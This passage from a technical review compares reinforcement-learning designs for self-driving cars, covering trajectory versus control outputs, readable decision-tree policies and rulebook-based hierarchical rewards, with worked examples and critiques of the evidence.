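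The team compared the agent with an exhaustive search through the paths on the grid. Over 1,000 simulated drives, the agent's peak jerk averaged 0.19, against 0.41 for the search, and its peak curvature averaged 0.30, against 0.74. The agent also produced a plan in 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 7.9 for the search, but changed lanes slightly more often. Its paths were smoother partly because it could place points anywhere across the road, while the search was limited to fixed positions.

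Coad and colleagues say they can guarantee no collisions if the obstacles don't move, perception is correct and the car plans far enough ahead. All their obstacles were stationary. They conclude that their method leads to fewer collisions and smoother rides than agents that output control commands, but they never trained such an agent. Bogdoll and colleagues later made that comparison under a rulebook reward. Coad and colleagues' own reward was a hand-weighted sum of seven costs plus bonuses and penalties, so a readable plan can still come from an unstructured reward.

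Two years later, the Chinese technology company Baidu released a platform for training planners on recorded traffic. *ApolloRL* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) describes 60,000 short scenarios taken from 300 hours of real driving. The agent's action is a list of 15 positions and headings, spaced 0.2 seconds apart to cover three seconds. A controller carries out the first 1 to 1.5 seconds, and the agent may change the rest at its next decision.

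Trajectories also make exploration harder. An agent learns by varying its actions at random, and a small random change to a steering command still produces a path that a car can drive. Baidu's first version varied each point of the trajectory independently, which produced paths with unrealistic acceleration and jerk. The final version varies the distance and direction from each point to the next, within the car's physical limits, and an optimiser smooths the result.

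On sets of fewer than 100 scenarios, the agent reached the highest reward in more than 90 per cent of the scenes after 10 to 20 rounds of training. This result seems to cover the scenarios used for training, and Gao and colleagues give no detailed performance figures. They report that the agent handled some scenarios better than Baidu's on-road system but could not replace it in real road tests.

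Trajectories were still rare in Zhu and Zhao's 2021 count but are now a standard output. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of driving models that combine images, language and actions, lists a sequence of future positions as one of three main output formats. *CarPlanner* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to generate several candidate trajectories, and its developers report that it beat the best learned and rule-based planners on nuPlan at the time. *PlanRL* (2026) proposes a trajectory-planning architecture for expert driving agents trained by reinforcement learning.

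*Plan-R1* (2025) includes a good example of how a visible path lets people check a planner's speed. In one nuPlan scene, the human driver's recorded path contains a stretch of speeding. The Plan-R1 planner, fine-tuned with rewards based on driving rules, plans a path without speeding. Anyone can verify this by dividing the distance between points on the path by the time between them. However, the path doesn't show why the planner chose that speed, because the network that produced it is still opaque.

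### Policies small enough to read

Another approach keeps the control commands but makes the policy readable. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the neural network with a small decision tree. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added highway simulations and a user study.

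A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one input with a threshold. The answers lead to one of several endpoints, called leaves. In the most readable of these trees, each leaf holds a short formula that calculates the command from one to three inputs.

The tree that the team explain in full comes from Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a program fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. One branch reads as follows. If the left leg is not touching the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 metres per second and the craft's angular velocity is above zero, then:

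main engine = 2.1 × tilt + 0.2

side engine = 9.8 × tilt − 0.5

At a tilt of 0.1, the commands are 0.41 and 0.48. A person can do this calculation by hand, see which tests led to the commands, and change a threshold that looks wrong. A driving tree works the same way, with inputs such as the distance to the car in front.

Such trees are hard to train. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each guided by how it would change the output. Slightly moving the threshold of a yes-or-no test usually doesn't change the output, so it provides no guidance. Earlier researchers trained a "soft" tree, in which each test mixes all the inputs and gives a probability for each branch. They then hardened it by keeping only the most heavily weighted input in each test and forcing a definite answer. When Paleja and colleagues tried this on a lane-keeping task, the return fell from 465 to −43,526.

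Their solution is to harden the tree throughout training, so the tree being trained is the same one that drives. The hard tree chooses each command, but the learning algorithm calculates its adjustments as if the tests were still soft. With two inputs per leaf, the tree scored 459 on lane-keeping, close to the best neural network's 478.

The trees performed up to 33 per cent better than neural networks in driving tasks, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The 33 per cent figure comes from one task, in which a car must smooth out the surrounding traffic on a multi-lane ring road.

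| Policy | Parameters | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with three inputs per leaf | 269 | 1,281 |
| Small network | 221 | 646 |
| Medium network | 3,266 | 1,240 |
| Large network | 83,458 | 1,012 |

The tree leads the average of the three networks by 33 per cent, but the medium network by only 3 per cent. The parameter ratio compares the tree with the large network; the medium network has about 12 times as many parameters as the tree. In the other three driving tasks, the readable trees and the best networks scored about the same. That is still a strong result, since it suggests that making the policies readable barely lowered their scores in these tasks. All four tasks are simple, though, and the policies receive exact positions and speeds rather than camera images.

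The highway test is closer to ordinary driving. The car joins a simulated stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan and leaves at the last exit. The best tree, with four leaves and 49 parameters, had no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes in ten drives, and it earned a slightly higher return than any of the three networks. The largest network, with 71,426 parameters, had one collision. The other four trees made between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes each, so the choice of tree mattered a great deal. Ten drives are also too few to establish safety.

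Small trees are also easier to verify. Each leaf applies to a fixed range of values for every input, so a program can go through the leaves and calculate how far an input would have to change before the command left an allowed range. This takes time proportional to the number of tests and inputs. The equivalent problem for neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

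A user study tested whether people can read the trees by asking 34 participants to work out the commands from a policy and its inputs. They were more accurate and much faster with the tree than with a neural network, and they rated the tree more interpretable. A version of the tree written as a paragraph worked about equally well. Practice did not help, and seeing a picture of the traffic did not significantly change the ratings.

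This experiment tests whether people can follow the rule, not whether they can predict where the car will go. To predict that, they would have to apply the tree again at every time step while imagining how the traffic moves. Paleja and colleagues concede that a steering angle may mean little to an ordinary user even when the tree that produced it is clear.

Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026), in *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, try to fix this by having the tree output several future commands at once. In one version, the car carries out only the first command and the user sees the rest as predictions. Training rewards both good performance and accurate predictions. In another, the car averages the commands that several recent plans assigned to the present moment. The best trees started as copies of a neural network that already output sequences of commands. They matched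 neural networks in three of four simulated environments, with up to 80 per cent fewer parameters. Software would still have to convert the future steering values into positions before checking them against most traffic rules.

The larger obstacle is the size of the tree. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that one kind of tree with formulas in its leaves is interpretable only to the extent that it is small, and city driving may need a large one. *SPOT* (2025), which proposes a new way to train tree policies, calls finding a good tree of limited size notoriously difficult. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) fits a tree to the decisions of a trained neural network and then cuts branches away. Paleja and colleagues object that such a tree only approximates the network. In their own tests, however, trees trained to imitate a network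 sometimes did very well, and one had the highest score of any policy on a figure-of-eight road.

The inputs must be readable too. A person can understand a test such as "gap greater than 25 metres", but not a test on the brightness of one camera pixel. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier tree methods needed hand-made features or structured inputs, and tries to remove that limitation. In a real car, a neural network would probably still have to turn camera images into distances and speeds, and the tree could not explain that network's mistakes.

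### Drawing what the network perceives

Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020) addressed perception directly in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent compresses camera and lidar images (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) into a short list of numbers, its internal state. One network turns this state into control commands, and another turns it into a bird's-eye map showing the road, the planned route and nearby vehicles. The simulator supplies correct maps for comparison during training, but afterwards the agent produces the map from its sensors alone.

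Across 10,000 frames in CARLA, the average difference between the drawn and correct maps was 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. This average can hide serious mistakes, because a missing car affects only a small part of the picture. The map was more useful for explaining individual crashes. In one collision at an intersection, the other vehicle was missing from the map. In another, a vehicle was partly blocking the agent's lane, but the map showed it in its own lane. Chen and colleagues suspect low image resolution in the first case and a lack of similar training examples in the second.

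With this map, an engineer knows whether to work on perception or on decision-making. But the map only shows that the internal state contains certain information, and the steering network may ignore some of it. If the car had crashed into a vehicle that was correctly drawn, the engineer could not have used the map to explain why. Chen and colleagues concede that their method gives no intuition about how the policy makes its decisions.

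### How the reward changes attention

Many recent driving networks use *attention*, a mechanism that gives each input a weight and combines the inputs accordingly. The weights add up to 1, so giving more attention to one part of the scene leaves less for the rest. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini et al., 2026) investigates whether the choice of reward affects these weights.

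The three agents compared had the same architecture, training data and initial random seed, but different rewards. The *basic* reward subtracts 1 point for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light. The *minimal* reward adds 0.2 points for progress along the route and subtracts 0.2 for leaving it. The *complete* reward also includes terms for comfort and speeding, and a penalty that grows as the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds.

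Of the networks' 280 inputs, 200 describe the shape of the road, 40 describe the nearest road users, 10 mark the route, and the other 30 cover traffic lights and the car itself. The team recorded the attention weights while the agents drove through eight-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings.

| Reward | Scenes | Attention to the route | Attention to the road's shape |
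|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 7.1% | 63.2% |
| Minimal | 50 | 33.5% | 42.7% |
| Complete | 50 | 16.4% | 52.1% |

The agent with no reward for following the route gave the route little attention. The minimal and complete rewards contain identical route terms, so the difference between those two agents must have another cause. The team attributes the difference to the extra safety penalty drawing attention towards other road users and the road. Other road users received 5.6 per cent of the complete agent's attention and 4.2 per cent of the minimal agent's.

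In the 31 scenes where collision risk varied most, the complete agent's attention to other road users also tended to rise with the risk, with an average correlation of 0.29 within each scene. Pooling every moment from all the scenes gave a correlation of only 0.09, because quiet and busy scenes differ in other ways. In a few scenes, the two agents reacted in opposite directions. In one of these, the correlation was 0.61 for the complete agent and −0.39 for the minimal agent.

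Benabdelouahad and colleagues also describe a "vigilance prior", a tendency to attend to other road users even when nothing is wrong. In 16 of the 26 scenes with enough calm driving to compare, the complete agent gave other road users more attention during the calm periods, by an average of 151 per cent across those 16 scenes. The gap was absent or reversed in the other ten.

The study is a useful start, but it provides weak evidence that the reward alone caused these differences. The team analysed one trained network per reward, and two networks trained with the same reward might also differ. The agents also drove differently, so they did not face identical situations. The basic agent's figures come from only three scenes, two of which ended in a crash.

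Researchers also disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Benabdelouahad and colleagues summarise the dispute, which began in research on language. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often do not match gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that the weights can be informative if researchers validate them properly.

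A network might give a cyclist a large attention weight and yet steer the same way if the cyclist were absent, in which case attention would be a poor guide to why it steered that way. Removing the cyclist from the simulation and rerunning the scene would be a more direct test. Benabdelouahad and colleagues avoid the dispute by claiming only that rewards shape attention, not that attention explains decisions. If that narrower claim is right, attention could help designers check a reward. For example, if they add a penalty for near misses and the network's attention to other road users doesn't change, they have a reason to investigate.

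### The case for direct control

Defenders of control commands argue that each layer between the network and the wheels adds a part that people must design and that can fail. Coad and colleagues' system needs a grid, a safety check and a controller, and Baidu's also needs a trajectory smoother. Chen and colleagues make a similar case against modular driving software. They say that hand-written rules make cars too cautious and may need redesigning for each new situation, and that the modules become so entangled that the system is expensive to maintain.

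A planner also limits which manoeuvres the agent can choose. The smooth curve in the lane-change example begins and ends with no sideways movement, which suits normal driving but rules out some emergency swerves. Bogdoll and colleagues' agent could choose only sideways offsets, so it could not decide to slow down. These limits are specific to particular planners, and a more flexible format would remove some of them, but Baidu's team found that a longer list of free points is harder to learn.

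The best experimental evidence for direct control comes from drone racing. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) compares policies trained to follow a fast path calculated in advance with policies rewarded for progress through the gates. The path-following policy worked well in an idealised simulation but failed in one with realistic physics. The planned path did not allow for delays or for errors in the model of the drone, while a policy rewarded for progress was free to find other ways through. A car on ice might have the same problem if its controller tried to follow a path that the tyres could not hold.

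The comparison with road driving is imperfect because the racing drone followed a precomputed path at the limit of its abilities, whereas a driving planner makes a new plan every second or so and usually stays far from the limits of the tyres. The loss of freedom therefore matters mainly in emergencies. Direct control also has drawbacks in ordinary traffic. *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that small fluctuations in a network's output can cause frequent changes in steering and acceleration, and proposes combining abstract targets with continuous commands. Li and colleagues add that continuous commands are harder to learn and to execute stably, and recommend matching the level of action to the task.

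Developers could also keep direct control and forecast the car's path by simulating the policy a few seconds ahead. The car would keep its full range of manoeuvres, and software could check the forecast against traffic rules. But the forecast depends on how the simulated traffic behaves, and if a real driver behaves differently, the policy may respond with commands that the software hasn't checked. A trajectory planner must predict traffic too, but its controller follows the approved path until the next plan replaces it. A fixed planner with hard safety limits can restrict that path further.

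## The case for a rulebook inside the reward

Software can check a planned path against traffic rules before the car moves, but the rules sometimes conflict. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane on a road with a solid centre line, a driver must either cross the line or wait behind the lorry indefinitely. A rulebook resolves such conflicts in advance by giving the rules an order of priority.

Advocates of structured rewards want to build a ranking of driving rules into the reward, so that an agent learns which rule to follow when two conflict. Engineers and regulators could then read and debate the priorities, which is hard to do with hand-tuned weights.

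### Rules as violation scores

Rulebooks come from nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes them. The company's planner searches possible trajectories for the best one under the rulebook, so it doesn't use reinforcement learning.

A rule is a function r that takes a complete outcome x, including the movements of every road user, and returns a number. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse violations. A speed-limit rule could return 1 whenever the car exceeds 45 kilometres per hour. But then a car with a good reason to speed would have no incentive to keep the violation small. Censi and colleagues prefer to multiply the time the car spends above the limit by its highest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred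 to human bodies, so that the car still brakes when it can't avoid an impact. They don't forbid any outcome, because a car may have only bad options and must still choose the least bad.

The order of priority is a *preorder*, which may rank some rules above others and leave some pairs equal or unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if x makes up for every rule it violates more than y does by doing better on a higher-ranked rule:

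whenever r(x) > r(y), some rule r′ ranked above r has r′(x) < r′(y)

If the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares two outcomes on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only if they tie.

### When crossing a solid line is right

In the simplest example, a car is moving too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid a collision only by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses it.

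A second example has four possible paths, which violate three of the rules as follows:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stays behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b: squeezes past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c: crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d: crosses it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Being blocked is the worst violation in this rulebook, and path length matters least. Leaving the lane and passing too close fall in between and are not ranked against each other. Path c is better than path a because it does better on the top rule, even though it leaves the lane and is longer. It is also better than d because it is shorter. The rulebook does not rank b against c, since each violates a different one of the two unranked rules.

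Censi and colleagues see this gap as an advantage. A regulator could fix only the priorities that matter and let manufacturers settle the rest. If a manufacturer ranks clearance above lane keeping, the order is c, d, b, a, and its cars cross the line. If it ranks lane keeping first, the order is b, c, d, a, and its cars stay in the lane and pass with less clearance. They prove that adding such a priority, or adding a new rule below all the others, never reverses a strict preference expressed by the original rulebook.

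The order can also encode a contestable ethical choice in a form that people can see. In one test, the planner controlled a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both coming slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed 12.9 metres to stop. Under a single rule against collisions, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before hitting the other vehicle. When the team gave avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and had a harder collision for which it was not to blame.

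NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups, including rare rules such as not scaring farm animals. They argue that the priorities concerning safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

*ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, also ranks groups of rules, and the ranking can differ between scenarios. Its algorithm swaps the groups' priorities until the rulebook matches people's judgements of sample trajectories as closely as possible.

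### From a ranking to a number

A planner can use a rulebook to judge which of two outcomes is better, but reinforcement learning needs a number after every step. Bogdoll and colleagues proposed a way to calculate that number from a rulebook. They consider the usual unstructured rewards and hard-to-interpret control commands unsuitable for complex situations in which one traffic rule overrides another. Their test case comes from German traffic law, which generally forbids drivers to cross a solid line but makes an exception when something blocks their lane.

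Their reward has two parts:

r = r_ego + r_rulebook

r_ego = r_finish + r_speed × l

Here r_finish is 60 if the car reaches the end of the route in its original lane, 10 if it gets that far but ends up elsewhere on the road, and 0 otherwise. The speed term r_speed is −1 when the car drives slower than 10 or faster than 50 kilometres per hour, and l is the distance it covered in the step. The rulebook part adds up the violations:

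r_rulebook = sum over all rules of (P × f × c)

For each rule, f is −1 if the trajectory violates it and 0 otherwise, and c is a scaling factor that the designer sets by hand. P is the product of the *hierarchy coefficients* ρ of the rule's level and every level above it. For the two rules about lanes and roads, the reward also multiplies the penalty by the distance l.

| Rule | Formula | Level | ρ normally | ρ during an exception |
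|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | G(no_collision) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay in lane | G(in_lane) | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Stay on road | G(no_out_road) | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |

The formulas use *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. G ("globally") means that the condition must hold at every moment, so a trajectory with even one point outside the lane violates the second rule. The language also has operators for "next", "finally" and "until", which these three rules don't use.

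Suppose a car drives 5 metres in the opposite lane during one step, at a permitted speed and without hitting anything. With a made-up scaling factor of 3 for the lane rule, the reward for that step is

without the exception: 1 × 1 × (−1) × 5 × 3 = −15

with the exception: 1 × 0.1 × (−1) × 5 × 3 = −1.5

The exception leaves the collision penalty unchanged. If the scaling factor for collisions were 50, hitting something in the same step would bring the totals to −65 and −51.5.

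The exception can change the best behaviour over a whole drive, but whether it does depends on the hand-set scaling factor. If the detour takes 30 metres and the car then finishes in its own lane, its undiscounted return is 60 − 90 = −30 without the exception and 60 − 9 = 51 with it. A car that stops behind the obstacle gets roughly 0, because the speed penalty is multiplied by the distance covered, so the exception makes going round the better choice. With a scaling factor of 1, the detour would return 30 even without the exception, and going round would already be better than stopping.

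This reward is also less hierarchical than the original rulebooks. In normal traffic, all the coefficients are 1, so the reward is an ordinary sum with hand-set factors. The hierarchy takes effect only when the car approaches an obstacle, when it reduces the penalty for breaking lower-priority rules.

### Rulebooks and trajectories, separately and together

Bogdoll and colleagues built 1,000 scenarios in CARLA and used 800 of them for training. Each scenario had an 80-metre route with an object blocking the lane. The agent received a bird's-eye image of 128 by 128 pixels that showed the road, the obstacle and the planned route. For the first 3,000 of 40,000 training steps, it trained on ordinary driving without obstacles.

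They tested Rainbow, a model-free learning algorithm, and DreamerV3, a model-based one that learns to predict how its surroundings will respond and uses those predictions to improve its policy. The team used DreamerV3 for a four-way *ablation*, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. They measured how far the car got along the route and gave it a finishing score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

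| Output | Reward without exceptions | Reward with exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Control commands | Failed to master the task | No clear improvement |
| Frenet trajectories | Large improvement | Best result |

Rainbow with control commands also failed, with or without the rulebook, and the team did not try it with trajectories. The output format seems to have mattered more than the reward. The rulebook may not have helped on its own because an agent that can't yet steer round an obstacle gains little from a smaller penalty for leaving its lane. Once the agent could produce usable paths, the rulebook sped up learning and raised both scores.

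This is good evidence that trajectories made the task easier to learn, but weaker evidence against control commands in general. The control agents had only three settings for acceleration and three for steering, and had to make many of these choices in sequence to get around an obstacle. The trajectory agents chose a sideways offset, which a standard formula and a controller turned into motion at a fixed target speed. The two kinds of agent also received different feedback. The rulebook checked a whole planned path, including future violations, but for control commands it could check only the car's current state.

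The agent's speed was fixed, so it could not choose to wait, and the experiment did not test the conflict between safety and progress that critics of unstructured rewards worry about most. Both scores measure completion, so they don't show how often the agents crossed a line unnecessarily. Even the best agent failed some scenarios, mostly by returning to its lane too early.

The rulebook contained three rules, and Bogdoll and colleagues leave to future work whether the method scales to more. They also used *ground truth*, exact information from the simulator, to decide when an exception applied. This is a limited problem because the reward is needed only during training, though on the road the agent would have to recognise the situation from its own image. A simulator can easily report an object in the lane, but reporting that a police officer is waving traffic through a red light would be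 harder unless someone had programmed that situation.

### Reading the situation from images

A language model that understands images could replace ground truth. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) used one to describe each scene as a set of true-or-false statements, such as "the road is wet". Logical rules based on the UK Highway Code then determine which requirements apply. For example, the highest acceptable speed is the lowest of four limits, set by the road layout, nearby road users, the weather and visibility. This rule adapts to rain, unlike the fixed target speeds in older rewards.

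The driving model first learned to imitate an expert. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the team sampled several steering and throttle commands for each scene, predicted where each would take the car, and checked the result against three rules on speed, following distance and giving way. A command scored 1 for each rule it satisfied and −1 for each it broke. The reward was the average of these scores over the rules that applied, plus a small bonus for the share of rules satisfied, minus a penalty for departing from the expert's command. In tests on recorded simulator data, the best version raised the share of checks passed from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent.

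However, averaging the rule scores does not rank the rules by importance. If all three rules apply, a command that fails to give way to a pedestrian but satisfies the other two scores 0.37 before the imitation penalty, the same as a command that gives way but is slightly too fast. The tests were also open-loop and used the same system of checks as the training. If the language model misses a pedestrian, the rule about giving way does not apply, and the test records no violation.

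### Turning a safety model into a reward

*Balancing Progress and Safety* goes further than Bogdoll's reward by always applying a hierarchy. The paper comes from the same German research centre and shares several authors with both Bogdoll's study and the 2024 review that recommended rulebooks. Its reward scales most terms to magnitudes between 0 and 1 and gives each level of the hierarchy a weight.

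| Level | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| End of the drive | Reaching the goal, colliding or leaving the road | 50 |
| Traffic rules | Any violation, such as speeding | 1 |
| Progress and risk | Distance along the route; danger from other road users and obstacles | 1 each |
| Driving style | Closeness to a target speed and to the centre of the lane | 0.25 |
| Comfort | Acceleration, jerk and steering rate | 0.0625 |

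From progress downwards, each weight is a quarter of the one above. When a drive ends at the goal, in a collision or off the road, only the top level counts for that step. The collision penalty depends on speed:

−50 × (0.5 + 0.5 × v/6)

where v is in metres per second and 6 is the car's maximum speed. A collision therefore subtracts between 25 and 50 points. Leaving the road always subtracts 50, so the reward treats it as worse than hitting another vehicle at anything below full speed, an odd choice for a reward meant to put safety first.

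The main novelty is the risk term, which draws on *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). RSS defines a safe distance between vehicles, classifies any situation with less distance as dangerous, and prescribes a proper response. Whoever did not respond properly is responsible for a crash. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that RSS aims to guarantee that a car never causes an accident, though it could still be involved in one.

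The safe distance assumes the worst. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates throughout its reaction time and only then brakes, fairly gently:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

In this formula ρ is the reaction time, not a hierarchy coefficient. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v and u, a is the rear car's acceleration, b is its braking, and B is the front car's braking. *Balancing Progress and Safety* sets ρ to 0.3 seconds, a to 6, b to 4 and B to 8 metres per second squared. If both cars travel at 4 metres per second, then

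d = 1.2 + 0.27 + 4.2 − 1 ≈ 4.7 metres

A car needs 5.7 metres between itself and a stationary obstacle, because the obstacle has no braking distance to subtract. Two cars driving towards each other need about 11.4 metres between them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in the formal verification of RSS, points out that both cars share responsibility for avoiding the collision in this case.

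The reward turns these distances into a penalty that falls smoothly as the gap grows. Along the direction of travel, for a car following another, it is

((gap/d)⁴ + 1)⁻⁴

The penalty is 1 when the cars touch, 0.78 at half the safe distance and 0.06 at the full distance. A second penalty works the same way with fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthways and half a metre sideways, and the risk term is the average of the two penalties. For vehicles on crossing paths, the reward uses a worst-case time to collision instead of the RSS distance. If several road users are nearby, only the most dangerous one counts.

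The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues had found no reinforcement-learning agent that used RSS, so using it in the reward was new. An RSS term gives the agent a warning well before a crash, which a plain collision penalty cannot do. But it gives up the guarantee that makes RSS attractive, because other terms in the reward can outweigh it. When RSS is a safety layer instead, it overrules the planner whenever the distance is too short.

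### Fewer collisions, more cars off the road

The team tested the reward at junctions without traffic lights in CARLA. The agent chose a target speed and a sideways offset, from which a planner generated a Frenet trajectory. They trained three agents, adding levels of the reward one stage at a time, and tested them on unfamiliar junctions at three traffic densities. These are the averages across the three densities:

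| Outcome | Rules and progress | Plus style and comfort | Plus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 27.3% | 48.6% | 60.7% |
| Collided | 53.3% | 50.7% | 29.6% |
| Left the road | 19.2% | 0.1% | 9.7% |

The paper reports 21 per cent fewer collisions on average than with the baseline rewards. That figure appears to be the difference between the last two columns, 21 percentage points. In relative terms, the risk term reduced collisions by about 42 per cent.

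Part of this gain came from cars that left the road instead of colliding. If both outcomes count as failures, the failure rate fell by 11.5 points, from 50.8 to 39.3 per cent. The team call the extra departures a necessary trade-off for keeping a safe distance. That may be right when the alternative is a serious collision, but their own reward treats leaving the road as worse than colliding. The absolute figures are also poor. At the highest traffic density, the best agent collided in 38.8 per cent of its drives, with a top speed of about 22 kilometres per hour.

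The experiment shows that a detailed risk term helps, but it provides little evidence about the value of the hierarchy. All three agents used the same weights for the levels they shared, and the baselines lacked some of the levels. The experiment did not include the obvious comparison with an agent that has the same terms but equal weights.

### Why progress ranks so high

Rulebooks usually place progress near the bottom. In nuTonomy's illustration, it ranks alongside comfort, below every safety rule. *Balancing Progress and Safety* instead gives progress the same weight as risk, because otherwise the agent might learn never to move.

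At 4 metres per second, the agent receives 4/6 ≈ 0.67 points for progress per step. If progress had the same weight as comfort, the agent would receive only 0.04. A slight risk penalty would then cancel the reward for moving forward, and junctions nearly always involve some risk.

A planner such as nuTonomy's can rank progress low because it moves on to the next rule whenever two trajectories tie. If a rule only requires a minimum clearance, many safe trajectories have a violation of exactly zero, and the planner can choose between them by progress. Continuous risk scores rarely tie. A moving car is almost always at slightly more risk than a parked one, so a strict ranking with such a score at the top would keep the car parked. Designers therefore have to treat risk below some threshold as zero or trade risk off against progress. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) ranks progress below risk and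 lane keeping, but its agent keeps the objectives separate during learning.

### When a weighted sum keeps the order

Suppose three all-or-nothing rules have weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. Breaking the first subtracts 1 point, while breaking both of the others subtracts only 0.3125. The sum therefore ranks any two single steps in the same order as the rulebook. With weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.5, the two rankings would sometimes differ, because breaking both lesser rules would subtract 1.1, more than breaking the first.

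In general, each weight must be larger than all the weights below it combined. If each level has one rule and its weight is β times that of the level above, the lower levels add up to less than

β + β² + β³ + … = β/(1 − β)

times the weight of the rule above them. This is at most 1 when β is 0.5 or less. The factor of 0.25 in *Balancing Progress and Safety* and the 0.1 in Bogdoll's reward both pass, provided that the hand-set scaling factors are equal.

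Priorities are harder to preserve when scores are graded. If one action earns 0.1 more for progress but loses 0.2 more for driving style, the other action gets the higher total, even though progress ranks above style. The priority order is certain to hold only when the actions differ by a large amount on the higher level.

Time is a bigger problem, because the agent maximises the return, which adds up penalties over the whole drive. With weights of 1 and 0.25, the agent does better to break the more important rule once, losing 1 point, than to break the lesser rule five times, losing 1.25. To preserve the priority order over a drive of T steps, β must be no more than 1/(T + 1). For a drive of 400 steps, this makes the weights 1, 0.0025 and 0.000006, so the third rule would have almost no effect on learning.

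The reward in *Balancing Progress and Safety* has this weakness. The team removed the penalty for running out of time so that the agent would be free to wait behind an obstacle. But the driving-style level still penalises standing still, because the car is below its target speed:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 0)/4 = 0.125 points per step

A collision at 3 metres per second subtracts 37.5 points, as much as 300 undiscounted steps of waiting. Approaching the obstacle also adds risk penalties, so it probably takes more than 300 steps for waiting to become worse than colliding. The hierarchy is correct at every step, but the penalties for a long wait can still add up to more than the penalty for a collision.

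Bogdoll's reward avoids this problem by multiplying its speed and lane-keeping penalties by the distance covered, so a car that stands still in its lane loses no reward, however long it waits.

### Rewards that preserve the ranking

Defenders of rulebooks can reply that a reward should score a whole trajectory once. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this for a planner and prove that their formula never reverses the order. For N rules, with rule 1 the most important, the reward is

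R = sum over i of (a^(N−i+1) × s_i + m_i/N)

Here s_i is 1 if the trajectory satisfies rule i and 0 if it doesn't. The margin m_i measures by how much the trajectory satisfies or breaks the rule. The constant a must be greater than 2, and each margin must lie between −a/2 and a/2.

With three rules and a = 2.01, the value Veer and colleagues use, the weights are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. A trajectory that satisfies only the first rule gets 8.12 points, and one that satisfies only the other two gets 6.05. The average margin can change the comparison by at most a, or 2.01, so it cannot reverse this lead of 2.07. The margins only break ties between trajectories that satisfy the same rules. The proof applies the same reasoning to any number of rules. Requiring a to be greater than 2 corresponds to requiring β to be less than 0.5, with a little room left for the margins to break ties.

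The formula also saves computation. In the worst case, a planner that handled the hierarchy directly would have to solve 2^N problems for N rules, one for each combination of satisfied rules. Veer and colleagues solve only two, first scoring a tree of 7,776 rough trajectories and then refining the best one with small adjustments, and they produce a new plan about 7 to 10 times a second. The adjustments require a smooth function, so the team replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a steep curve. This makes the ranking approximate for trajectories that only just satisfy or break a rule.

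In simulation, the same six rules produced sensible behaviour in several situations without retuning. When a stationary car blocked the lane and the planner's car was going too fast to stop, the planner's car moved into the next lane, or onto the hard shoulder if there was no gap. It stopped when it was slow enough to do so, because the minimum-speed rule ranked below the rules against crossing lane lines. That ranking would also keep the car behind a broken-down vehicle indefinitely. The weights can't fix this because they preserve the ranking, and this rulebook lacks the rule against being blocked that Censi and colleagues ranked highest in theirs.

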